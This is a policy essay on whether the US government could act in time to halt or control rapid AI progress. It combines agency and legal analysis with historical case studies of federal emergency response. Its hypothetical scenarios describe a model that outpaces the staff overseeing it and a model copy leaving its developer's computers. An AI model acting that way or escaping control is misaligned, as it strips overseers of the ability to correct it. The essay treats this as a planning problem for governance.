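# Could the US government respond in time to rapid AI progress?

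## What would it mean for the government to respond in time?

Several American companies are trying to build advanced AI, meaning systems that do nearly all intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as leading human experts. People in the field call the most capable current models frontier models, and the companies that build them frontier developers. The question is whether the federal government could step in, if it needed to, before one of these companies succeeds.

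*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company's newest model speeds up its AI research tenfold. The managers know the risks but fear a less careful competitor, so they hand the model more and more of the research, until few of the staff understand the experiments. Within a few days to a few months, the model far surpasses top human scientists. Wasil and colleagues argue that within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, the government should halt development of the system, call AI and national security experts together, and secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but it gives a fair idea of what people are asking of the government.

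The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from noticeably speeding up AI research to far exceeding human experts. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years. The argument for expecting a takeoff is that better AI does AI research faster and so produces better AI, in a feedback loop. Wasil and colleagues consider this loop plausible but not certain, and researchers' models of it give different estimates of how fast it would run.

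### Who can act in Washington

The president can usually act fastest, by issuing an executive order, which is a written instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress and that a later president can revoke. White House staff draft these orders and settle disputes between departments, and the agencies carry them out. Congress passes the laws that give the agencies their powers and approves their funding. Courts can suspend a government order while they decide whether it is lawful.

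Congress has not put one department in charge of AI, so each relies on powers and duties it has for other reasons. The Commerce Department controls exports, including those of advanced chips. It also houses a small AI-testing centre, CAISSI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and CAISI until 2026. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI for the military. It includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which has deep expertise in hacking and codebreaking. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks. The Treasury is responsible for the financial system, and the intelligence agencies watch for foreign spies who might steal a model.

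A single task can involve most of these offices. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a scheme through which companies could show the government new models before release. The three had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and Commerce's standards institute. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to fall under the scheme, after consulting other officials. Commerce already ran a voluntary testing programme, but the order gives it only a consulting role.

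Coordination means getting agencies with separate powers, budgets and aims to act on one plan. It can fail even within a department. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to drop the frontier developer Anthropic from military work after a dispute over the limits the company wanted on the use of its AI. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, kept working with Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

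*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, proposed that CAISI lead the agencies on AI risks, alongside a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council. President Trump instead named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, on 4 October 2026 to head a "Super Intelligence Force" that reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026). (Federal documents now say "super intelligence" for AI, on the president's orders.) The force has 120 days to deliver a report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A month later, the Justice Department announced its own task force. Its duties, listed in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026),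 include preventing the department's investigations from interfering with one another and handling its contact with Clayton's group.

Execution is the separate task of turning a decision into a working result, with staff, money, rules and tools. Even if a task force gets every agency to agree that someone should test a model, the test will not happen until some office has qualified testers, secure computers and access to the model.

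Congress could supply clearer powers. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill, includes independent audits, mandatory incident reports and an emergency authority, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Courts could then take such powers away, or at least delay their use. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal risks, identifies three grounds for challenging limits on AI development: free speech under the First Amendment, the rules that bind agencies, and the Fourteenth Amendment. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) expects that a company under a compulsory order would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which judges can sometimes do within days.

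### From asking questions to taking over a project

An intervention is any government action on AI development that is binding or effective. Possible interventions range from minor to drastic, and the more drastic ones have a weaker legal basis.

Obtaining information is the least demanding step. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, includes a power to demand information from companies. President Biden issued an order under it that made AI developers report on their training runs, their safety tests and how they protected their model weights, but that order is no longer in force. When Rozenshtein wrote, the Act was set to run only through September 2026, so any later use depends on a further extension. The Super Intelligence Force is due to examine whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security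 breaches.

The next step is testing. Under the June order, companies may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to outside partners. Earlier drafts reportedly said 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) interprets the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. It matters more for timing that the 30 days are counted back from a release, because in the scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the model becomes dangerous while only the company's own staff are using it.

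Restricting a release goes further, because the company loses sales. Commerce did this in June 2026 with an export-control letter that led Anthropic to switch off its model Claude Fable 5 for all customers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law novel. Anthropic objected to how Commerce had acted, but said in a statement printed in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Such a block keeps a model from customers but does not by itself stop the company from training the next one.

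Halting a training run means making a company stop the computation that produces a new model. The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies two ways to do this under existing law, both using the Defense Production Act. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its conditions, or it could order companies that don't to prioritise other work. The memorandum describes such a use of the Act as unprecedented and unlikely. By its account, no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the related power to prioritise contracts to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to stop production.

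The most extreme response would be for the government to take over an AI project. Wasil and colleagues describe a national laboratory with security clearances for key staff and computers cut off from the internet, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has forecast a similar government project. The legal basis for a takeover is weaker than many people assume. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes the Defense Production Act, which some see as a licence to nationalise industry, as a collection of different authorities, some of them narrow.

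### The reaction-time test

Reaction time is the time from the first credible warning to a government measure that works in practice. Available time runs from the same warning to the point after which a given intervention can no longer work. The government responds in time if:

detection + decision + legal authority + execution < available time

The first delay, detection, ends when officials know that something is wrong. The second, decision, ends when someone senior enough picks a response. The third is the time it takes to find or create a legal power and defend it in court, and the fourth is the time it takes to carry out the decision. Wasil and colleagues instead divide the process into detection, escalation and response. During escalation, a junior official who has heard something alarming must find and convince the right superior. This can easily take weeks, because a model that is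 good at AI research may not sound dangerous to someone who has never thought about the feedback loop.

Adding up the time each step takes slightly overstates how long the government needs, because lawyers can work while the president is still deciding. But speed at one step doesn't make up for another step that is blocked. For example, a president who decides in an hour still can't act without the legal power to do so.

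In a hypothetical case, a company's internal tests show on day 0 that its new model speeds up AI research tenfold. On day 60 a copy of the model gets out of the company's computers, and from then on halting the training run achieves nothing. Officials hear about the test results on day 10. The president takes 20 days to decide on a halt, the lawyers take 20 more, and shutting the run down and checking that it stays down takes 15. The government finishes on day 65, five days too late.

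Now suppose that the company plans to start selling the model on day 90 and that officials only want to block the sale. They again hear on day 10, decide in 10 days, find an existing export rule in 5 and put it into effect in 2. The block takes effect on day 27, well before the sale, so the same government, facing the same facts, responds in time. But blocking the sale doesn't stop the copy that gets out on day 60.

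A small step taken earlier could have made the halt happen in time. If the law had already required the company to report such results within two days, detection would have taken 2 days instead of 10, and the total would have been 57 days.

### When does the clock start?

The invented case counts time from the appearance of a striking capability. It could also count from the experts' first warning of the danger or from a disaster. The table shows when the same halt comes, in days from each of the three starting points, if the experts first warned a year before day 0 and the disaster is the copy's escape.

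| Clock starts at | Detection | Decision | Legal authority | Execution | Reaction time | Available time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert warnings | 10 | 400 | 20 | 15 | 445 | 425 |
| Striking capability | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 65 | 60 |
| Disaster | 0 | 2 | 5 | 15 | 22 | 0 |

The halt comes too late in every row, but for different reasons. Officials who start early have far more time but much weaker evidence, so they take longer to decide. After a disaster, officials don't need convincing, but there is nothing left to halt. The numbers are made up, and modest changes to them reverse the result. If officials acted on the experts' warnings within 300 days, for example, they would finish 80 days early.

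People disagree about which warning was the first credible one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. If his testimony counts, Washington has already used three years of its time to respond. People who want a measured capability first will choose a later date, and may wait a long time for agreement about what the measurement means. Wasil and colleagues think scientists may not fully agree until an emergency is dangerously close. CNAS describes the same difficulty for policymakers, who would like to act on evidence but have mostly projections, and who can't just wait for evidence because good safeguards take time to develop.

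A limited accident early in a slow takeoff might frighten officials and still leave them years to act. But in a fast takeoff, the first accident anyone notices could come too late for a halt to help.

### The answers people give

Many observers think the government is too slow to respond in time, whatever the president wants. The Institute for Law & AI warned in a memorandum that major federal legislation on AI might be months or even years away, and an agency without powers, money or staff cannot acquire them in a few weeks.

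Others expect the government to mobilise once it is alarmed, because frightened officials can do in days what they had put off for years. Wasil and colleagues lean towards this view for the later stages of their scenario, when they think the United States would likely nationalise AI development.

Others think that whether the government can respond in time depends on how long takeoff lasts. Even a clumsy government would get several tries over a takeoff lasting years, but a very good one may not manage a single halt if takeoff lasts only weeks.

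Finally, some people believe that the government will choose not to act. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing of an AI order in May 2026 after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology figures objected overnight. The president signed a nearly identical order in June, which rules out compulsory licensing. If the government is unwilling to act, faster agencies would not help, because nobody would tell them to start.

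## How quickly has Washington acted in past emergencies?

The table shows how long the federal government took to handle seven well-known problems, split into two intervals. The first runs from a credible warning to the decision to act, including any time spent getting legal authority. The second runs from that decision to a result that worked, so it mostly measures execution.

| Case | Warning | Decision | Working result | Warning to decision | Decision to result |
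|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Einstein writes to Roosevelt, 2 Aug 1939 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants, 28 Dec 1942 | First test, 16 July 1945 | 3 years 5 months | 2 years 7 months |
| Bank rescue | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 Sept 2008 | Bush signs the rescue law, 3 Oct 2008 | First money reaches the banks, 28 Oct 2008 | 18 days | 25 days |
| COVID-19 vaccine | Health agencies start talks, 9 Jan 2020 | Government announces Operation Warp Speed, 15 May 2020 | First shots, 14 Dec 2020 | 127 days | 213 days |
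| COVID-19 test | Health agencies start talks, 9 Jan 2020 | Lead scientist presents a plan, 15 Jan 2020 | Laboratories get a workaround, 26 Feb 2020 | 6 days | 42 days |
| HealthCare.gov | None | Obama signs the health law, 23 Mar 2010 | Website copes with heavy use, 1 Dec 2013 | None | 3 years 8 months |
| Hurricane Katrina | Forecasts point to New Orleans, 26 Aug 2005 | Bush declares an emergency, 27 Aug 2005 | Last stranded crowds leave, about 3 Sept 2005 | 1 day | About a week |
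| 11 September attacks | CIA learns that a suspect has entered the country, March 2000 | Suspect goes on a watch list, 24 Aug 2001 | None before the attacks | 17 months | None |

Quick decisions did not always produce quick results. The two fastest decisions in the table, on Katrina and the coronavirus test, led to two of the best-known failures. The start dates are also debatable, and moving them makes much difference to how fast the responses appear, especially in the cases that people remember as fast.

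### Slow starts

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a standard example of how quickly the American government can act, but it started slowly. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 warning that a bomb might be possible. Gosling (2010) writes in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, that Roosevelt was preoccupied with the war in Europe and took more than two months to see the economist carrying the letter. The president was persuaded by breakfast the day after they met, and a Uranium Committee held its first meeting within ten days.

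But Roosevelt had only decided to look into the matter. The committee got its first money, $6,000, in February 1940. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's war research, asked the National Academy of Sciences whether uranium would be useful in the war. One panel told him in May that a bomb might be possible, though not before 1945. A second panel told him in July that it could promise no immediate applications.

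A British report changed Bush's mind a few days later. It estimated that ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would make an enormous explosion, recommended a way to produce the uranium, and said that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Officials had known since 1939 that a bomb was conceivable, but now they had a plan whose cost they could estimate. Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor.

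Even then, the project lacked an organisation that could carry it out. The first Army officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a production site in Tennessee, though the scientists pressed him to buy it. Colonel Leslie Groves replaced him as overall head on 17 September 1942, and within two days Groves had moved to buy the site and secured a higher priority for materials. Roosevelt approved the full programme that December.

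Gosling thinks no single decision created the project, and that the essential pieces were in place by January 1942. Dating the decision to that month would shorten the first interval to about two and a half years and lengthen the second to three and a half.

Not all of the early delay was the government's fault. In 1939, Enrico Fermi, who led the main experiments, thought a bomb was unlikely, and nobody identified plutonium until February 1941. More money in 1940 might have saved some time, but nobody yet knew what to build with it. The same could be true of AI if officials get a warning before researchers know which safeguards work.

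Operation Warp Speed, the joint effort by the health and defense departments to produce a COVID-19 vaccine, took seven months from its announcement to the first shots. A typical vaccine takes ten years or longer, according to the trade publication HSToday. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes how the companies saved time. They combined trial phases or ran them side by side, and some did animal studies at the same time as human trials. They also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, in some cases with the government bearing the financial risk. They still tested each vaccine on a small number of people before starting large trials.

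Warp Speed's seven months don't include the work done before it began. Vaccine research started in January 2020, and by the end of March the first American trials were under way and the government was awarding contracts. Some companies could also reuse data from earlier vaccines built on the same technology. Warp Speed accelerated this work, and a programme that started from nothing in May would have taken longer.

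It also had trouble distributing the doses. By the end of January 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses towards a goal of 300 million. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports complaints that states often didn't know how many doses they would receive, or when. GAO had asked the health department for a national distribution plan the previous September.

The bank rescue of 2008 looks like the fastest of the three. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve, the central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG under an emergency lending power it already had. The Treasury wanted to spend far more, which required a new law. It sent Congress a three-page proposal on 20 September. The House of Representatives rejected a bill on 29 September, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version on 3 October. Even during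 a panic, it took almost three weeks after Lehman's failure to get a new power through Congress, compared with a day to use an existing one.

Washington had a warning six months before Lehman failed, when another investment bank, Bear Stearns, came close to collapse in March 2008. In April, Treasury staff drafted a rescue plan that they called "break the glass". Counted from March, the law took more than six months to pass. The draft plan probably saved some time in September, but Treasury still had to win the votes in Congress.

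### Fast decisions, slow results

The coronavirus test is the clearest case of a good decision that the government carried out badly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, began developing a test in January 2020, around the time the first American case appeared. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, describes how the work went.

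CDC gave the job to a research laboratory that had two or three scientists, a budget of at most $300,000 a year, and no procedures for manufacturing test kits. On 15 January its lead scientist told managers the work needed about 20 more people. About 13 came, some part-time. Colleagues remembered the lead scientist calling other parts of CDC to plead for help, while those offices tried to keep their own staff.

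The team also took risks to save time. It pressed another CDC laboratory to make the chemicals for the test at the same time as the viral material for checking it, although that laboratory normally kept the two jobs apart to avoid contamination. CDC then shipped the kits before finishing quality control.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must authorise such tests, took one day to approve CDC's complete application. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), ten public health laboratories had reported faults with the test by 10 February, and 26 by 12 February. But the FDA still assumed that dozens of laboratories could use it. The agency normally dealt with test developers, not with the laboratories that ran the tests, and it learned from the press that fewer laboratories were testing than it had expected.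 It asked CDC for the number on 21 February and was told that seven laboratories were testing.

On 26 February the FDA let laboratories leave out the component of CDC's test causing most of the trouble. Three days later it allowed qualified laboratories to start using their own tests before applying for authorisation. Many of them hadn't known they could apply. CDC's manufacturers released more than a million tests in the first week of March, so the government recovered quickly, but it had lost most of February.

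After acting on an emergency, a government may therefore also have to detect that its own measure isn't working. In the coronavirus case, that took at least eleven days, even though the FDA received the first complaints immediately. The government would likewise need to check whether an order to stop training an AI model was working.

The response to Hurricane Katrina was similar. In July 2004, federal, state and local officials had rehearsed for a major hurricane striking New Orleans, in an exercise called Hurricane Pam. President Bush declared an emergency two days before Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005. Before the levees broke, the government had detected the threat, decided to act and had the legal authority to do so. But officials lacked buses, working communications and a shared understanding of who was responsible for what, so tens of thousands of people waited for days in a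 stadium and a convention centre.

The health department had three and a half years to prepare HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Its launch on 1 October 2013 became an emergency. About 250,000 people tried to use the site at once, five times as many as officials had expected. The site began to fail within two hours, and six people were able to choose an insurance plan that day.

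The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors for its case study of HealthCare.gov. It considers the lack of a clear leader the most critical failing. Officials spent so long on policy that they left too little time for the technical work, and they kept changing the requirements well into 2013. People who heard bad news about the project did little about it. Managers never formally discussed delaying the October launch, partly because some staff wrongly believed that the law set the date.

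Five days before the launch, officials discovered that the site could handle far fewer users than planned. They asked a contractor to double the site's computing capacity in 72 hours. The contractor rented planes to fly in equipment and more than doubled it. But the extra capacity could not fix the software, which was faulty and which nobody had tested from end to end.

After the launch, the same agency got the site working for large numbers of users in two months, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment period. It brought in outside experts, ranked the faults by importance, and had staff and contractors work as one team. One official said afterwards that the agency had needed "an organizational surge".

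Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government never got as far as deciding how to respond. The CIA learned in March 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom it had linked to al-Qaeda, had flown to Los Angeles that January. It did not put him on a watch list until late August 2001, and the FBI was still looking for him and an associate when they helped hijack a plane. The official inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, found many cases in which one agency held information that another could have used. To fix this, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, but it did not reorganise the intelligence agencies until December 2004. An early sign of danger from AI may be even harder to pass on, since a private company could have it before any agency does.

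### What the fast cases had in common

A leader's power to take people and supplies from offices that would rather keep them seems to matter more than having one person in charge. Groves had that power because the president and the secretary of war stood behind him. The coronavirus test also had one person in charge, but that person could only plead with other offices for staff. Warp Speed had two leaders, a scientist and a general, and the bank rescue depended on both the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve. People who study these episodes still tend to look first for a strong leader, which Groves was and HealthCare.gov suffered for lacking.

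Having enough money to pay for failures saved time, because nobody had to wait to see which approach worked before starting the next stage. In May 1942 the scientists couldn't tell which of four methods of making bomb material would succeed, so they recommended pursuing all four. Groves's committee later dropped one and took the other three straight to full-scale plants, without the usual trial plants. Warp Speed similarly backed six vaccines, two of which were authorised by January 2021. The bomb project had spent about $2.2 billion on its plants, towns and research by the end of the war, and the two vaccine departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

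This kind of spending was possible because the goal was known. A test can show whether a bomb explodes, and a trial can measure how many vaccinated people fall ill. Trials of the two vaccines authorised in December 2020 showed an efficacy of about 95 percent. The bank rescue had a looser goal. The Treasury had asked for money to buy bad mortgage assets, but after the law passed it bought shares in the banks instead, which it could do because Congress had given it wide discretion. Making an AI model safe is a much harder goal to check than building a bomb or a vaccine that works, but switching off a training run is no harder to check.

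The fast cases also relied on private firms that already knew how to do most of the work. Groves tried to recruit the chemical company DuPont, which at first resisted and doubted that enough plutonium could be produced by 1945, but later designed and built the plants. The vaccine companies brought their own research. But relying on private firms does little to explain why some efforts succeeded and others failed, because HealthCare.gov also had contractors, and several of them worked on both the broken site and the repaired one.

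Political agreement may have been the hardest condition to arrange in advance. The bomb got full funding only after Pearl Harbor, and the House passed the bank rescue only after its first vote against it had sent stock prices down. Secrecy also spared Groves most of the ordinary politics of a large public project. At HealthCare.gov, by contrast, some officials were less willing to delay a site that wasn't ready because they feared a late launch would help opponents in Congress repeal the law.

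Comparing a project before and after a change is better evidence than comparing two different projects. The Manhattan Project had the same scientists, president and task before and after September 1942, and much the same was true of HealthCare.gov before and after its launch. Both projects sped up greatly just after changes in who could give orders and how people worked together. But by then both could also build on years of earlier work, and everyone could see what was broken at HealthCare.gov. The two-month repair of HealthCare.gov therefore doesn't show that a new government AI team could work as fast starting from nothing.

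### Does this record apply to AI?

The seven cases were chosen because they are famous, which they became by going unusually well or unusually badly. The list leaves out emergencies that officials handled competently and everyone forgot, as well as crash programmes that quietly failed. Readers therefore can't use it to calculate how often the government responds in time, or how long it takes on average. The list would also leave out any other projects that failed despite strong leaders, plenty of money and a clear goal.

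These cases show that the federal government can move quickly, since it passed a $700 billion law in 18 days and helped to produce a vaccine in under a year. But high stakes don't always make it do so, because the stakes were high in every emergency here, including those where it was slow. By the dates in the table, both the bank rescue and the first usable fix for the coronavirus test took between six and seven weeks from warning to result. That would be soon enough in a slow takeoff, but it could easily be too late in a fast one.

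A more serious objection is that most of these efforts aimed to build or pay for something, whereas many AI proposals would have the government stop a private company from building something. DuPont, the vaccine makers and the banks all received public money. A company ordered to halt its best model would lose money and probably go to court. Officials used even the Defense Production Act to speed up production, for example by giving priority to 18 vaccine supply contracts.

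This difference doesn't always make restraint slower, because switching off computers doesn't require inventing anything. On the morning of 11 September 2001, minutes after a plane hit the Pentagon, an official at the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every aircraft over the United States to land, and about 4,500 of them soon did. He had never given such an order. But his agency could already see the planes on radar and talk to the pilots, who were used to obeying its controllers, and no airline wanted to keep flying. An agency that could monitor AI companies' computing centres as closely, and had equally settled authority over them, might be able to halt a training run within hours. Otherwise, it would first have to find out what was running and where, and then argue about whether it had the right to intervene.

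From the start of the coronavirus outbreak, private laboratories needed the FDA's permission to use their own tests, so the longer officials took to work out what was going on, the longer most laboratories waited. With AI, training would usually continue while officials decided what to do, because a company in the United States doesn't need a federal licence to train a model. Under a licensing rule, companies would have to wait for the government. That could be valuable in a fast takeoff, but very harmful if the rule turned out to be a bad one, as the testing rule was in February 2020.

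These intervals measure how quickly the government acted, not whether it was right to act. Roosevelt approved the bomb project because he feared that Hitler would get there first. Gosling reports that German scientists were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, and that the Allies did not learn of this lack of progress until 1944. By then, the Manhattan Project had been running at full speed for more than a year. Officials who believe they are in an AI race with another country could be mistaken for just as long.

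Acting quickly can also lower quality. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell blood tests for past coronavirus infection without its review, as long as they had checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. By the end of April, 164 of these tests were on the market, and some were unreliable. In May the FDA changed its policy and gave the manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorisation.

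## What slows federal action, and which steps can emergency powers skip?

The FDA's policy on blood tests saved time by skipping a step that might have caught unreliable tests. Emergency powers usually save time this way. Most ordinary steps exist to give someone a chance to object or spot a mistake, and an emergency order is fast because it removes or postpones that chance.

The table lists the steps a new federal rule for AI developers might have to go through. A simple measure wouldn't need all of them, and several can overlap.

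| Step | Usual time | Who can block or delay it | Emergency shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a law | No typical time | Either house of Congress, 41 senators, the president | Use an existing law |
| Getting money | Up to 18 months | Congress | Extra funding, in days or weeks |
| White House review | 60 days, sometimes 120 or more | The budget office, other departments | Shorten or waive it |
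| Public comment and final rule | Median of 401 days | Companies and other critics | Skip prior comment for "good cause" |
| Waiting period for a major rule | 60 days | Congress, by repealing the rule | Skip it for "good cause" |
| Hiring | 101 days | Personnel and ethics officials | Temporary appointments, in weeks |
| Top Secret clearance | 148 to 243 days | Investigators and security officials | Preliminary approval, in about 24 days |
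| Buying services | Months, sometimes two years | Losing bidders | Orders under existing contracts, in weeks |
| Lawsuits | Days for a suspension, months or years for a final ruling | Any company affected | None |

### Laws and money

The government needs a new law when no existing law gives it the power it wants. Both houses of Congress must pass the same text, and 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate. The president can veto a bill that passes. The framers of the Constitution wanted lawmaking to be difficult so that a short-lived majority couldn't easily take away people's rights or property.

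Most bills never pass, so an average time to passage would mean little. But Congress can act quickly when its procedures remove the obstacles. For example, it can repeal recent agency rules by a simple majority in both houses. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group critical of these repeals, found that 15 of them took 48 days on average, and that one took 12. Repeals are easy, though, because members only vote yes or no on an existing rule. To pass a law on advanced AI, they would have to agree on which models it covers, which department is in charge and what officials may order a company to do.

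An agency with a new power may still lack the money to use it. The Constitution forbids spending that Congress hasn't approved, which gives elected members control over what officials do. Agencies start planning a budget about 18 months before the year it covers. Congress last passed all its regular spending bills on time in 1996. When the bills are late, Congress usually extends the previous year's funding and bars agencies from starting new programmes. It can move faster in an emergency. The White House asked for coronavirus money on 24 February 2020, and the president signed an $8.3 billion package 11 days later.

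### Writing the rules

Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, which must normally publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and answer them in the final version. This lets the people affected by a rule point out its mistakes and makes it harder for officials to impose rules without warning.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 rules from four agencies. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that the sample didn't represent all agencies or rules. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a much shorter time, a median of 401 days, with 46 percent of the rules it counted taking less than a year.

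These figures conflict less than they seem to. GAO started counting when an agency began work on a rule, while Cato started at the first public notice, so Cato's figure leaves out the early drafting. GAO also used an average, and in a sample of 16 rules, a single rule that takes 14 years raises the average by about eight months.

A first rule on frontier AI would probably take longer than the median rule, because it would be technically difficult and companies would contest it. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that rules took over four years on average when the agency had asked for public input before drafting a proposal. It also says it is unclear whether the extra round of comments causes the delay or agencies just use it for the hardest rules.

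The White House budget office reviews important rules before agencies publish them, so that the president's staff and other departments can object. The review typically takes 60 days but can take 120 or more, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*. Of the 12 rules in GAO's sample that the office reviewed, 10 changed as a result. One change let makers of dietary supplements keep samples for two years instead of three. GAO didn't judge whether the changes improved the rules, so its findings don't establish whether the reviews justified the delay.

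A major rule, such as one that affects the economy by $100 million a year, must then normally wait 60 days before taking effect, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GAO and the CRA* (2025) explains. This gives Congress time to review it.

Agencies can skip both public comment and the wait before a rule takes effect if they have "good cause", meaning that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. They do this often. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* cites a GAO finding that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. GAO later found that, between January 2013 and January 2025, agencies cited good cause for about 71 percent of the major rules they issued first and opened to comment later.

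An agency could therefore issue an emergency AI rule within weeks if a law already gave it power over the subject. The rule would be easier to challenge in court, because a judge can throw it out if the emergency wasn't real or if officials caused the rush by waiting too long. A judge could decide that officials waited too long on AI, since experts and company executives have been warning Congress about it since at least 2023.

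### Finding people and buying equipment

Federal agencies must usually advertise jobs publicly and check applicants against set criteria. These rules are meant to stop officials from giving jobs to friends and political supporters. OPM, the government's personnel office, reports in its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) that hiring took an average of 101 days in fiscal year 2024, and it aims to cut this to 80. GAO took about 103 days to fill its own key jobs that fiscal year, according to the GAO Office of Inspector General.

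The Trump administration has also restricted hiring. GAO (2026) reports that about 134,000 federal employees left in the first half of 2025, while agencies hired about 66,000. Another 144,000 had agreed to leave by the end of that year. Agencies could still hire, but they had fewer personnel staff and needed more approvals, so a new AI office would probably find hiring harder than the averages indicate.

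Many of the people involved would need security clearances, which are meant to keep secrets from spies and from people whom spies could blackmail. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators interview the applicant's relatives, colleagues and neighbours, and then officials decide whether to trust the applicant. ClearanceJobs (2026) reports that this takes an average of 243 days for contractors' employees: 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. Hiring more investigators would not be enough to fix the delay, because the decision takes longer than the investigation.

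The Performance Accountability Council's official *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts the clearance time for high-risk positions at 148 days, against a target of 75. The 148-day figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that the council's data differ from the contractor figures partly because they include many military recruits. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found significant problems with the reliability of the government's clearance data, so both sets of figures are rough.

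About 80 percent of people going through vetting can start work on a preliminary approval, before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). For high-risk positions, that approval takes about 24 days. Moving someone who already has a clearance within the Defense Department takes about two days. Preliminary approval is less useful for secret work, because some agencies restrict what a person with only an interim clearance may do.

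Clearances also exclude many AI experts. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues studied how the government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, they note that non-citizens can't get clearances, and that non-citizens received 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates American universities awarded in 2022. Some agencies also reject people for past drug use that other agencies would overlook.

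Buying services or equipment can be slower than hiring. The government usually has to let companies compete for a contract, to get a fair price and prevent corruption, and choosing a supplier can take up to two years. A losing bidder can complain to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide, and work on the contract normally stops in the meantime. In cases of "unusual and compelling urgency", an agency can skip open competition, and a complaint no longer stops the work. An agency that already has a suitable contract can place an order under it, which takes a few weeks to two months. But setting up such a contract takes several months or more, so it has to be in place before the crisis.

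### How procedures accumulate

Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, argues in *Recoding America* (2023) that agencies are slow largely because procedures pile up. After a scandal or a failure, Congress or an agency adds a safeguard, and hardly anyone removes the old ones. Officials learn that they can get into trouble for breaking a procedure but rarely for following one that produces a bad result. In California's unemployment office, she met a claims worker who was still learning the rules after 17 years there.

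Agencies don't use all the shortcuts the law gives them, because an official who skips a competition or a round of public comments has to justify it in writing and may face an audit, whereas nobody audits the official who took the slow route. It's hard to say how much delay the accumulated procedures cause. The agencies that the Government Accountability Office studied in 2009 kept little data on how long each requirement took, and some rules take a long time because their subject is difficult.

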